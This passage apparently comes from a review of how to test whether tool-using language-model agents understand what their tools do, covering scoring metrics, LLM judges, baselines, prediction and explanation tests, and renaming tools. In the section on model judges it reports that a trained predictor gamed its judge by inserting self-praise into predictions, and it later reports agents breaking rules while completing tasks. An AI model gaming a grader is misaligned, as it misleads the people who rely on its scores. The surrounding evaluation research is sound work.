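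### Scoring a written answer

Exact match is the simplest way to score free text, but it marks a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs at all. Softer measures can give high scores to wrong predictions. *MemWM* shows both problems by altering true results from its three environments in known ways. Reworded but correct versions all scored zero on exact match. Versions with the wrong object or location, which would mislead anyone planning the next step, still scored 0.93 out of 1 on word overlap because nearly all the other words were right.

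Embedding similarity is a common alternative to word overlap. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close the two lists are. This method works better when the wording differs, but it may give "Room 4 is now free" and "Room 4 is still booked" a high score because they are about the same thing. Before relying on an embedding, the evaluator can run the same stress test on it, rewording some true results and adding one false fact to each of the others, and check whether the scores separate the two groups.

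Field-by-field comparison turns the predicted and actual results into lists of facts. Precision, P, is the share of predicted facts that are true, and recall, R, is the share of true facts that the model predicted. The usual summary is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose `move_event` changes three things and the model predicts only the new time. Then P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. If the model predicts all three changes and two others that don't happen, P is 0.6, R is 1 and F1 is 0.75. The lists should contain only facts that the call could have changed. If they cover the whole calendar, a model that copies the old state gets nearly everything right.

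In the stress test, field-by-field scoring gave 1.00 to reworded results and 0.15 to those with a swapped object or location. Its advantage was smaller on predictions that models had actually made. An annotator who couldn't see the scores judged 200 of these, and *MemWM* reports how often each measure ranked a faithful prediction above an unfaithful one. For the online shop, exact match did so 63 per cent of the time, word overlap 89 per cent and field-by-field scoring 95 per cent. For the household tasks, word overlap reached 98 per cent and field-by-field scoring 99.5 per cent. Word overlap may be adequate where real mistakes garble a lot of text, but in a tool-use test the important mistake is often a single wrong identifier.

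Field-by-field scoring has two weak points: how facts are extracted and how fields are weighted. When a language model alone extracted the facts for the science tasks, it sometimes repaired deliberately corrupted predictions, and at least one of them got a perfect score. When fixed rules handled the common sentence patterns and the language model was only a fallback, no corrupted prediction in a check of 64 samples scored above 0.25. In the online shop, adding a memory to one predictor improved its score by 0.070 under the original weights, but by anywhere from 0.005 to 0.077 under the alternatives. An evaluator who chooses weights after seeing the answers can therefore make a gain nearly disappear, so the weights should be set in the written plan.

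### Letting a model judge

When results are long and varied, evaluators often use another language model to judge the predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,170 transitions in seven domains: calls to external tools through a standard protocol, web search, terminal commands, software engineering, Android apps, web browsing and desktop computers. The transitions come from runs of five strong models on nine existing benchmarks. The model under test writes the whole next observation, and the judge compares it with the real one, scoring it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The benchmark score is the average of these marks, rescaled to 0–100.

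The judge's instructions sensibly require an exact match only for content that follows from the call and the earlier steps, such as the text of a file the agent wrote. Timestamps, process numbers and content that was already in the environment, such as the version of an installed program, only have to be plausible. Even with this leniency, the best score on web search was 37.8, compared with 70.1 on calls to external tools.

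Three candidate judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but some consistently gave lower scores than others. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, so a study has to use the same judge for every model.

Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues also trained their own predictors, with a reward based mostly on the same five marks, and found that a model could learn to raise its marks by inserting self-praise into the predicted observation, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, they required exact matches where the content was predictable, based part of the reward on fixed rules, and showed the judge only the prediction, not the reasoning before it.

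They also wrote a separate set of rule-based checks, which test whether a prediction reproduces errors, keeps track of earlier changes and follows explicit instructions. The two methods disagree about which model is best:

| Model | Judge's score | Rule-based checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, large | 58.7 | 67.1 |
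| Qwen3.5-397B, which it started from | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, small | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, which it started from | 47.7 | 48.2 |

The large predictor ranks first when scored by the judge and fourth when scored by the rules (second in the paper's text, but the paper's averages don't support that). Training on the judge's criteria may account for part of its narrow lead with the judge. The evidence for improvement over the starting models is much stronger, because the improvement appears under both scoring methods and at both model sizes. But the rule-based checks are not a fully independent test, since the team kept only the items on which the rules and the judge's criteria agreed.

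Only one of the five marks, factuality, measures whether the predicted facts are true, and models did worst on it. An agent that learned to write tidier predictions would raise its average mark without learning anything new about its tools. A test of whether agents understand what their tools do should therefore consider the factuality mark on its own.

### Scoring uncertain outcomes

Some results are uncertain even to someone who knows the tool well. Suppose offices can switch automatic room release on or off, 70 per cent of offices in the pool have it on, and the history doesn't show the setting. The best answer to "Will Room 4 become free?" is "yes, with probability 0.7". A right-or-wrong score gives this answer no more credit than "yes, certainly".

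A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability that it really assigns to the event. The Brier score, the best-known example, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the model states 0.7 and the room becomes free, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the room stays booked, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Over many such calls its average is

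0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A model that always states 1 averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and one that always states 0.5 gets 0.25. If a model states p and the event happens with probability q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The squaring is essential because with the absolute difference between p and the outcome y, the well-calibrated model would average 0.42 and the overconfident one 0.30, so the rule would reward false certainty.

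The evaluator can ask the model to state a probability, or ask the same question many times with random sampling and use the share of "yes" answers. The two methods can give very different results, since a model may answer "yes" every time and still say 0.7 when asked how sure it is. The evaluator therefore needs to use the same method for every model in the comparison.

### What a model could score without knowing anything

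Suppose the pool has 200 calls, and 140 of them change nothing. A model that always answers "no change" is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent that scores 73 per cent then looks barely better than no knowledge at all, but that depends on where it is right:

| | Right on 140 unchanged | Right on 60 changed | Overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 140 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
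| Agent | 98 | 48 | 73% | 75% |

The agent detects 80 per cent of the real changes, while the constant answer detects none. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, gives equal weight to calls that change something and calls that don't, and by this measure the agent leads by 25 points rather than 3. When the agent states probabilities, the equivalent baseline gives every call a 30 per cent chance of changing something and has a Brier score of 0.21.

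Bogomolov and Zharov's results contain a real case of this problem. Most of their models were strongly inclined to predict that a test would pass. Their recall figures for failing tests are all multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with 200 failures among the 435 cases. If so, always answering "passes" would have been correct 54 per cent of the time, and the published precision and recall imply accuracies of 55 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 64 for GPT-5.4 and 87 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 found only 47 of the 200 failures, but 96 per cent of its failure predictions were correct. It could evidently tell some failing tests from passing ones, but predicted failure only when the evidence was very strong. Asking it for a probability would have shown how much more it could distinguish.

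Numerical targets have the same weakness. On peak memory, the same small Qwen model had a slightly lower average error than GPT-5.5 (0.723 against 0.729). But when actual peak memory rose tenfold, the small model's predictions rose only about twofold on average, while GPT-5.5's rose more than sixfold. A model can keep its average error low by always predicting a value near the middle, so the evaluator should also report the error from predicting the same value every time.

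A more demanding baseline is a lookup table that gives each tool's most common result in the training data. If nine in ten events have a room, the entry "`move_event` frees a room" is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it is the same for every event. An agent that has memorised typical effects will do about as well as the table. To show that it understands when the effect occurs, the agent has to beat the table on events that never had a room.

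### Whose knowledge a prediction score measures

Many published prediction scores come from models trained specifically to simulate an environment, so these scores don't show what an agent learned by acting.

| Predictions | Who made them | What they are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models of Li and colleagues, *MemWM* and *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Dedicated predictors | How predictable the results are |
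| Prompted models of Li and colleagues and *Qwen-AgentWorld* | General models | What a model may know before training on these tools |
| Bogomolov and Zharov | Eleven general models, and one trained on records of running programs | General knowledge of how software behaves |
| Che and colleagues | Agents, questioned about a fixed set of transitions | What agents know after training |
| Reasoning traces in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | An agent at work on tasks | What the agent predicts unprompted |

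Dedicated predictors are still useful for testing an agent, because they estimate the highest score it could reach. In Li and colleagues' text game, where several wordings can describe the same state, even the trained predictor matched only 71 per cent of observations, so an agent that scored 65 per cent would be close to the estimated maximum. If a predictor trained on thousands of transitions can't determine whether Room 4 becomes free, the history probably doesn't contain the answer.

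The last row of the table concerns an agent's own predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares a model on terminal tasks before and after training on prediction. It checks each explicit prediction in the model's reasoning against what happened next. Accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent after the training. In one task, both versions had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that was rejecting the list's address. The earlier version expected that changing the routing settings would be enough, and ran out of time trying variations on that change. The later version predicted that the server would reject the address before the server checked the routing settings, so it changed the list of valid recipients and succeeded.

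This test is realistic because nobody prompted the agent to predict anything. But each version was scored only on the predictions it chose to make about its own calls, not on a shared pool of calls, so part of the rise could come from results that were easier to predict.

### When the agent knows but doesn't answer

A model may know what a tool does and still answer a question about it wrongly. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and agentic training can plausibly cause it, because the agent spends thousands of episodes writing tool calls and gets no reward for answering questions. When asked what `move_event` will do, the agent may issue the call instead of answering. It would then score zero on the prediction test, and the evaluator might conclude that training had destroyed its knowledge of the tool.

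This effect was large for the model trained on records of running programs. It predicted a running time of 0 milliseconds in 247 of the 435 cases, writing in its reasoning that it couldn't calculate the time precisely. Bogomolov and Zharov replaced each zero with 0.01 milliseconds, less than any true value, so that they could take logarithms. The model then had the worst timing error of the twelve. In more than half the cases, that error arose because the model didn't give an estimate, and we don't know whether it could have made a rough one.

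The opposite error can occur when the base model ignores the requested format, because training that only fixes its formatting will look like a gain in understanding. The evaluator should therefore report how many of each model's answers were unusable, and include control questions whose answers are already stated in the context, such as "What time is the budget review now, before the call?" A model that gets these wrong is having trouble with the test itself, so its other answers aren't evidence about whether it understands its tools.

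One remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. In Li and colleagues' text game, three examples raised GPT-5's score from 9.2 to 44.3 per cent. Three examples are very unlikely to have taught it the rules of a whole game, so it must have already known many of them. But the examples could have taught it the game's standard phrases, which improve its score under exact match. Examples about an unrelated tool, such as a library catalogue, show the form of the answer without revealing any facts about calendars.

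Another remedy is to compare log-probabilities, which works even on a model that answers every question with a tool call, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. If an agent does badly on written questions but its probabilities shift in the right direction after `move_event`, it probably still has the knowledge.

The strongest remedy is a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the answer format, with the same examples and number of steps for every model in the comparison. But this may also teach the content, and the two effects can be hard to tell apart. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a model only to predict terminal output and tested it every ten steps, including on other domains. Its score rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, with gains visible within the first ten steps. The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments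 respond. But terminal output contains little about what a search engine returns, and such early gains could also come from learning to write a complete, well-formed prediction.

To avoid teaching the model about the tools under test, the evaluator should leave them out of the fine-tuning examples. The examples can instead use invented tools whose effects the prompt states in full, so that the model only has to read them and answer in the right form. It also helps to save a copy of each model after, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and test every copy. Accuracy that jumps early and then levels off suggests that the fine-tuning helped the model use what it already knew, while a steady climb suggests that the model is learning something new. If the trained agent is much more accurate than the base model on the tools under test before this fine-tuning, but about equally accurate afterwards,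 the original gap was mostly a difference in how the two models answered questions.

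## Testing whether the agent can explain and anticipate consequences

An agent that correctly predicts the immediate result of `move_event` may still miss its later consequences. Suppose the agent moves the budget review from 2 pm to 3 pm, then the user changes their mind and the agent calls the tool again to restore the old time. The review is back at 2 pm, but each attendee has received two emails and the review has no room, because the first call released Room 4 and the second didn't rebook it.

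To test whether the agent can anticipate delayed effects and effects that depend on two calls together, the evaluator asks about a sequence of calls and a moment in time, such as "What will differ from the starting state at 5 pm if you make both calls?" The evaluator finds the correct answer by running copies of the environment. A delayed effect requires one copy with the call and one without, with the clock advanced equally in both. Otherwise, a reminder that the calendar would have sent anyway looks like an effect of the call. An effect that depends on two calls together requires four copies: one with neither call, one with each call alone, and one with both. A change that appears only in the last copy depends on both calls.

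### A company system with hidden workflows

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built WoW-bench, a large test of hidden consequences, in *World of Workflows*. It runs in a sandbox version of ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. The system contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that start automatically when certain records change. Agents act through 108 tools and can't see the workflows.

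In one example, an agent must assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to a user. Both require security clearance 4, which the user has, and the user already holds three other items. Assigning D succeeds, but D is the user's fourth item, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance to 3. This triggers another workflow, which takes away every item that requires clearance 4, including D. The agent sees only a success message, so it assigns E and breaks the rule that nobody may receive equipment above their clearance.

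The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 67 of them, the model reads up to five tool calls and lists the database changes they will cause. In another 67, it reads the changes and works out which calls caused them. In 50, it reads a finished run and identifies the broken rule and the call that broke it. In the remaining 50, it carries out a task itself in about 13 steps, while following a rule that the hidden workflows can cause it to break. In these last two groups, it sees either the tools' responses alone or the responses and a log of database changes.

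| Task (scores in %) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict changes, average overlap | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Predict changes, whole list exact | 5.4 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Infer calls, right tool | 77.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Infer calls, right tool and arguments | 27.3 | 18.3 | 28.1 |
| Diagnose broken rule, responses only | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Diagnose broken rule, with change log | 42.0 | 36.0 | 24.2 |
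| Reach the goal, responses only | 22 | 38 | 32 |
| Reach the goal without breaking a rule, responses only | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Reach the goal, with change log | 32 | 42 | 58 |
| Reach the goal without breaking a rule, with change log | 14 | 16 | 30 |

Overlap is the number of changes that appear in both the predicted and true lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. A predicted change matches a true one only if its table, column, old value and new value are all correct. For the diagnosis task, the paper calls the Gemini model Gemini 3 Pro in one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.0 per cent on that task without the log and 30.6 per cent with it. Claude Opus 4.5 took only the acting task, where it reached the goal and broke no rules in 8 per cent of cases without the log and 14 per cent with it.

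Predictions got worse over longer sequences of calls. The average overlap fell from 22–32 per cent for one call to 13–15 per cent for five. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes.

The acting task shows that a success rate can be a poor measure of side effects. Without the log, Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of those 16. With the log, it reached the goal in 29 and broke a rule in 14. None of the models recognised the tasks that the rules made impossible, even though the prompt asked them to report them. The samples are small, however. GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement with the log is a rise from 1 task to 7, and all 50 tasks come from ten templates.

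Gupta and colleagues' scores are best read as a baseline, because the study didn't train the models in the system it tested them on. The scores don't establish the study's conclusion that leading models suffer from "dynamics blindness" and don't simulate the system they act in. Nobody could deduce from general knowledge that a fourth piece of equipment lowers a user's clearance. Some errors also concern conventions rather than effects. When models gave the wrong user identifier, 73.5 per cent of the time they had written the username instead of the database's internal code. To learn what training adds, an evaluator would run the same tasks before and after training an agent in the system, ideally with one agent that sees change logs during training and another that sees only success messages.

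The log also changes what the acting task measures, because an agent that reads in it that the user's clearance has dropped doesn't have to foresee the drop. Better results with the log show that agents can use evidence of a side effect once it has happened, which is closer to explaining than to anticipating.

### Turning an explanation into checks

Models can explain a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and measured how often they failed questions about using a concept they had defined correctly. One model explained a rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and could still recognise that the words didn't rhyme. The paper treats this as an illusion of understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests instead that the model has real but poorly integrated abilities, and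 argues that behaviour alone can't show whether the relevant mechanism is missing or merely unused. On either view, a good explanation doesn't show that the agent will act on it, so evaluators have to score explanation and action separately.

The explanation also needs a score of its own, and fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. A better method is to make the agent commit to statements that a program can test. For each tool, the agent states what must hold for the call to work, what the call will change, and a case in which the same call would act differently. The evaluator then runs every statement in a fresh copy of the environment. For `move_event`, the results might look like this:

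| Agent's statement | How to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The event must not be locked | Lock it, change nothing else, and run the call | True: the call fails |
| Only the organiser can move the event | Run the call as another attendee | False: the call works |
| Every attendee gets an email | Compare the outbox before and after | True |
| Only the time and the outbox change | Compare the whole state | False: Room 4 is now free |
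| If the event had no attendees, the call would send no email | Remove the attendees and run the call | True |
| Repeating the same call does nothing more | Run it twice | False: 40 more emails go out |

To test a precondition that the agent has listed, the evaluator runs the call twice. In the first run, all the listed preconditions hold, so the call should succeed. If it fails, the list is incomplete. In the second run, the evaluator breaks only the precondition being tested, so that a failure can have only one cause.

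The contrasting case is the hardest part to fake, because the agent has to know which feature of the situation produces the effect. But an agent could still give a trivial answer such as "if the event didn't exist, the call would fail", which is true of almost any such tool. The evaluator can exclude these answers by requiring a case where the call still succeeds but changes different things. An agent could also avoid mistakes by making only a few obvious statements, so the score should include the share of real effects it mentioned.

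The idea of testing a repeated call comes from Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They built a simulated office and shop and labelled each tool by whether it reads the state, changes it or changes it irreversibly, whether repeating it has any further effect, and which records it touches. In their office, moving an event twice to the same time has the same effect as moving it once. An agent that describes how calendars usually work would say the same of `move_event`, and it would be wrong, because the second call sends another batch of emails.

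*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a similar format but doesn't execute the statements. Models write a "contract" for each of 100 synthetic tools, giving its preconditions, effects and risk, and a program compares this with a correct contract written in advance. The comparison takes little compute, but it accepts only terms from a fixed vocabulary, so a model gets no credit for a true effect that the vocabulary leaves out. Some models also received execution records. These came mainly from successful runs, so they show what a tool changes but contain little evidence about what would make it fail.

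### Separating an explanation from the documentation

An agent can pass many of these checks, like the prediction questions, by repeating the tool's description. The evaluator should therefore ask for the same explanation when the agent is given the full description, a shortened one, and none.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for this. It takes simple function-calling tasks, replaces the functions' names with meaningless ones and removes all the documentation. Easier versions restore either the description or the parameter names. In a chess environment, agents get several move-suggesting tools that have identical interfaces but differ in strength. These differences are undocumented, so agents can discover them only by using the tools.

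The experiments measured how well agents completed tasks, so the results don't show whether agents could explain the tools. The method also has another model read records of past runs and write new descriptions, which the agent then sees in its prompt. An evaluator has to remove these descriptions as well, or the agent may just repeat them.

If an agent has already trained on `move_event`, the test should remove the description but keep the name, because the agent may need the name to recall what it learned. Testing the base model in the same way controls for what can be guessed from the name. The trained agent could still answer correctly by reciting a description it memorised during training, so the most useful effects to ask about are those that the documentation never mentioned but the training observations revealed. For example, the description might have covered the emails but not the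 room, while later calendar queries during training showed that the room was free. If the trained agent can explain when the room becomes free and the base model can't, the agent probably learned this from execution.

Long explanations may contain useful information that doesn't fit a list of statements. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced *counterfactual simulatability*, a measure of whether a model's explanation of an answer helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict once without the explanation and once with it, and the difference measures what the explanation adds. To adapt this to tools, the evaluator gives a second model the tool's documentation and asks it to predict the results of calls in new states, then repeats the test with the agent's explanation added. Any improvement must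 come from something the documentation didn't make clear.

Tests of an agent's explanations can give different results depending on who reads them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain their own behaviour made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, so an evaluator who used only a weak reader would have concluded that the training worked.

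### Choosing a call with and without a prediction

An agent that can explain a tool may still ignore what it knows when it acts. An evaluator can test this by putting the agent in the same state under four conditions: choosing a call immediately, choosing after predicting the consequences, choosing after summarising the history at similar length, and choosing after being told the true consequences of each option. The summary condition controls for the benefit of writing more before acting. If even the true consequences don't improve the agent's choices, its problem is failing to use knowledge rather than lacking it.

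*World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write function calls and to predict the state each call would produce. When acting, the model writes several candidate calls, predicts the result of each, and submits the one with the highest predicted chance of success. It executes none of the others, which matters for calls that can't be undone, such as payments.

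With one randomly sampled candidate, the fully trained model succeeded on 84.3 per cent of requests. Using its predictions to choose among 64 candidates raised this to 88.4 per cent. But that is less than 2 points above the 86.7 per cent the same model reached by always writing its most probable call, without predicting anything. The benefit was larger for consistency. The share of requests on which all 32 attempts succeeded rose from 67.1 to 78.1 per cent when the model chose between two candidates each time.

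The model could also refuse when no candidate looked safe enough. At the chosen threshold, at least 94.5 per cent of the calls it submitted were correct, and the refusal rate fell from 23.8 per cent with one candidate to 13.3 per cent with 64. Guo and colleagues report that it also rejected many correct calls.

These results show that a model's own predictions can improve its choices, but the study reduced the resulting state to whether the call passed the benchmark's check, and it covered only single-turn requests. A model trained this way on the calendar would learn to predict "Event updated" or an error, but would not learn to predict what happens to the room. An earlier version of the model made this pass-or-fail prediction with 93.6 per cent accuracy while completing only 72.8 per cent of requests, which the paper presents as a gap between predicting and acting. The prediction task was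 also easier than it looks, because always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 71 per cent.

### When agents have a forecast and don't use it

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tests something close to the condition in which the agent receives the true consequences. Nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, worked on four kinds of task involving games, navigation and robots. Before acting, they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment. They also answered visual questions, with a video generator as the simulator.

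Some agents hardly used the simulator. On visual questions, five of the nine used it in under 1 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 never did. On the action tasks, usage ranged from 7 per cent for a small Qwen model to almost 100 per cent for Llama-4 Maverick. The paper reports that agents misused about 15 per cent of the predicted outcomes and that performance fell by up to 5 per cent, but its detailed results for the action tasks include larger falls. With access to the simulator, Llama-4 Maverick's average success rate dropped from 35 to 27 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to 48 per cent.

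Agents often got stuck planning again and again without making progress. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several options would have been more useful.

The usage rates don't apply to an agent's own knowledge, which it can consult without calling a tool. Mistakes in reading images or video don't apply to text-based tools either. Each simulated action also used up one of the agent's limited steps, which may explain part of the fall in performance. The finding that accurate forecasts don't guarantee better choices still applies. In the action tasks, the forecasts came from an exact copy of the environment, so their quality can't explain the failures. An agent that scores well on prediction questions may therefore need a separate test of whether it acts on its predictions.

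### Whether a predicted harm changes the call

Two matched cases can test this. In both, the user asks the agent to move the budget review and adds that the clients mustn't hear about the change yet. The cases differ only in whether the clients are on the attendee list. An agent that anticipates the emails to attendees should change its plan when they are, perhaps by asking the user how to proceed, and make the call normally when they aren't.

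Suppose the agent changes its plan in 33 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones over 100 such pairs. The difference of 28 points measures its sensitivity to the harm. An agent that always or never asks for permission would score zero. If the first agent correctly predicts the emails in 80 of the harmful cases when asked, it usually knows about the harm and usually proceeds anyway.

The evaluator can check whether the prediction itself affects the choice by adding the sentence "This call will email the clients" before the agent decides. If the agent changes its plan much more often with the sentence than without it, the agent can respond to the harm but doesn't reliably think of it during the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* proposes a similar preview for calls that change data, to stop agents from altering a whole series of meetings when the user meant only one.

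Cautious behaviour alone is weak evidence of foresight. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small Qwen model on examples that included asking for confirmation before irreversible calls. Its task success rose from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop with tools it had never seen. But in the shop, it lost much of its habit of asking for confirmation. They conclude that the model had tied the habit to particular tool names because it never saw the labels describing the tools' effects. Adding those labels to the tool descriptions improved confirmation on unseen tools only a little.

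### Which predictions matter for a decision

Yang, Wang and colleagues argue in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) that average prediction accuracy is the wrong measure when predictions are used to make decisions. A more accurate model can make the worse choice. Suppose that moving the review to 3 pm would cause a clash for 8 people and moving it to 4 pm would cause one for 10. A model that predicts 10 clashes at 3 pm and 9 at 4 pm is nearly right, but it would choose 4 pm. One that predicts 20 and 30 would correctly choose 3 pm, despite much larger errors.

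They also point out that some states matter much more than others, that small errors accumulate over several steps, and that a poor search procedure can hide a good predictor's accuracy. They therefore propose testing whether a model can tell if a whole plan will work, suggest useful next actions, and combine these abilities to plan alone.

They tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text environments. To test plan checking, they ran the first part of a correct solution in the real environment and had the model simulate the rest. Accuracy fell as the simulated part grew, and difficulty depended more on a few critical steps than on the length of the task. But every plan in this test was correct, so a model inclined to predict success would score better than it should. A calendar version should include plans that fail, such as one that moves the review away and back and expects it to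 still have a room.

A decision that concerns only an event's time doesn't depend on predictions about emails or rooms, so it can't test whether the agent understands those effects. The evaluator therefore needs decisions that depend on each effect, and should still report prediction accuracy for effects that none of the decisions involve.

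## Changing tool names and descriptions while the behaviour stays the same

Most of the tests so far depend on the agent's answers to questions, and an agent may answer badly for reasons unrelated to its tools. The evaluator can avoid questions by using a surface perturbation, which changes a tool's name, description or format but not its behaviour, and then measuring task success again. In the calendar, `move_event` might become `reschedule_entry` or just `z1`, but each call still changes the time, emails the attendees and releases the room.

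If a tool's documentation keeps the same content under a new name, an agent that chooses tools by reading their descriptions still has the information it needs. If its success rate falls anyway, it must have relied on something the evaluator changed, most obviously the familiar name. Training on outcome rewards allows this shortcut as much as imitation does. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) found in function-calling experiments that interface changes not met in training cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 per cent.

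The inference holds only if the new names and descriptions are no harder to use for an agent that reads them, which needs to be tested separately.

### How PIPE renames the tools

Gu and colleagues call their renaming method PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. It has four steps:

1. Choose two replacements for every action name, one a synonym and the other a meaningless symbol. In an online shop, "search" becomes "find" or `z1`, and "click" becomes "press" or `z2`.
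2. Put the new names wherever the agent would have seen the old ones, in the prompt and in later observations, and keep the description of what each action does.
3. Translate the agent's calls back into the old names before they reach the environment.
4. Reject any call that uses an old name, and return an error message.

With the translation layer, the environment itself doesn't have to change, so the tasks, the tools' behaviour and the scoring stay the same. The fourth step stops an agent from ignoring the new interface and still using the names it has memorised. Several reviewers also checked that each synonym conveyed the same action and didn't make the task easier or harder.

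The symbols sometimes make the text harder to read. In a crafting game, `z2` replaces the word "inventory" throughout, so the agent reads that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2".

Replacing a tool's name with a synonym is a weak test if the new name is too close to the original. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces only the first word of each name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. An agent could still recognise the tool from the other two words, so a stable score shows very little. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) avoids shared words, turning `currency_conversion.get_rate` into `fx_historical_lookup`. It also changes the tool's name, description wording and argument names separately before changing them all together, which helps show which of them the agent relies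 on. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also tests synonyms, small insertions and anonymous identifiers.

### Using untrained models to check the difficulty

Gu and colleagues ran PIPE on 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from AgentGym. They included models without the trajectory fine-tuning under study to check whether renaming makes tasks harder in general. If those models do as well after the renaming as before it, the new interface is probably still usable.

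For AgentBench, the trained agents included AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on recorded trajectories from the same environments. These are the scores in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
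| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14b had the highest score with the original names but lost almost all of it when two words were replaced with synonyms, while none of the GPT models lost more than 4 points. The symbol results are less clear, because GPT-5-mini's score also collapsed, although it had none of this training. The symbol version of the shop can evidently make a model fail for reasons other than a trained habit.

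Even the synonym comparison is incomplete, because it compares AgentLM with GPT models rather than with Llama 2, the model AgentLM was fine-tuned from. Llama 2 might have struggled with the renamed shop before any fine-tuning, but the study doesn't report its score.

### How much of the gain survives renaming

Gu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models before and after fine-tuning them on AgentGym trajectories. The results for Qwen3-8B show how much the environments differ. The scores for renamed tools are averages over synonyms and symbols.

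| Environment | Original names: before → after training | Gain | New names: before → after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | 10.8 → 86.4 | +75.7 | 13.9 → 82.6 | +68.6 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 60.1 → 86.2 | +26.1 | 53.0 → 63.3 | +10.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 → 51.0 | +5.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 | −12.5 |

About nine-tenths of the gain remains under the new names in the shop tasks, and two-fifths in the science tasks. Gu and colleagues interpret this partial transfer as a mixture of real learning about the tools and reliance on the interface. In the household tasks, the trained model does better than its base model under the old names but clearly worse under the new ones. The same is true of Qwen3-14B and the larger Gemma model, so testing these models only under the old names would show an improvement that disappears or reverses when the names change.

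The effect of training is better measured by the gain under new tool names than by the drop from old names to new, because the drop depends heavily on the model's starting score. In the AgentGym shop, training raised the small Gemma model's score by 57.4 points under the old names and 49 under the new ones, so most of the gain remained after renaming. Renaming lowered the score by 14.5 points before training and 23 after. The untrained model lost half of its 28.3 points, while the trained model lost about a quarter of its 85.8, so the larger drop in points is not good evidence that training made the model more fragile.

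### Environments with no drop

Renaming made little difference in some environments. In SQLGym, where the agent answers questions by writing database queries, the four trained models' average changes ranged from −1.5 to +1.75 points. In the crafting game, trained models lost between 4 and 8.5 points, about as much as the same models lost before training.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when there are few actions and plenty of examples, and memorise surface patterns when there are many actions. SQLGym has one action format and 3,000 training trajectories, whereas SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 trajectories. The AgentBench shop doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has only two actions and the AgentLM models' scores still collapsed there. It had far fewer trajectories than the AgentGym shop (351 against 3,930), but the models were also different. The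 AgentBench database environment has two actions as well. Renaming them didn't hurt the two smaller AgentLM models, but replacing them with synonyms cut the largest model's score from 42 to 2. Nobody has yet varied the number of actions while holding the model and the amount of training fixed.

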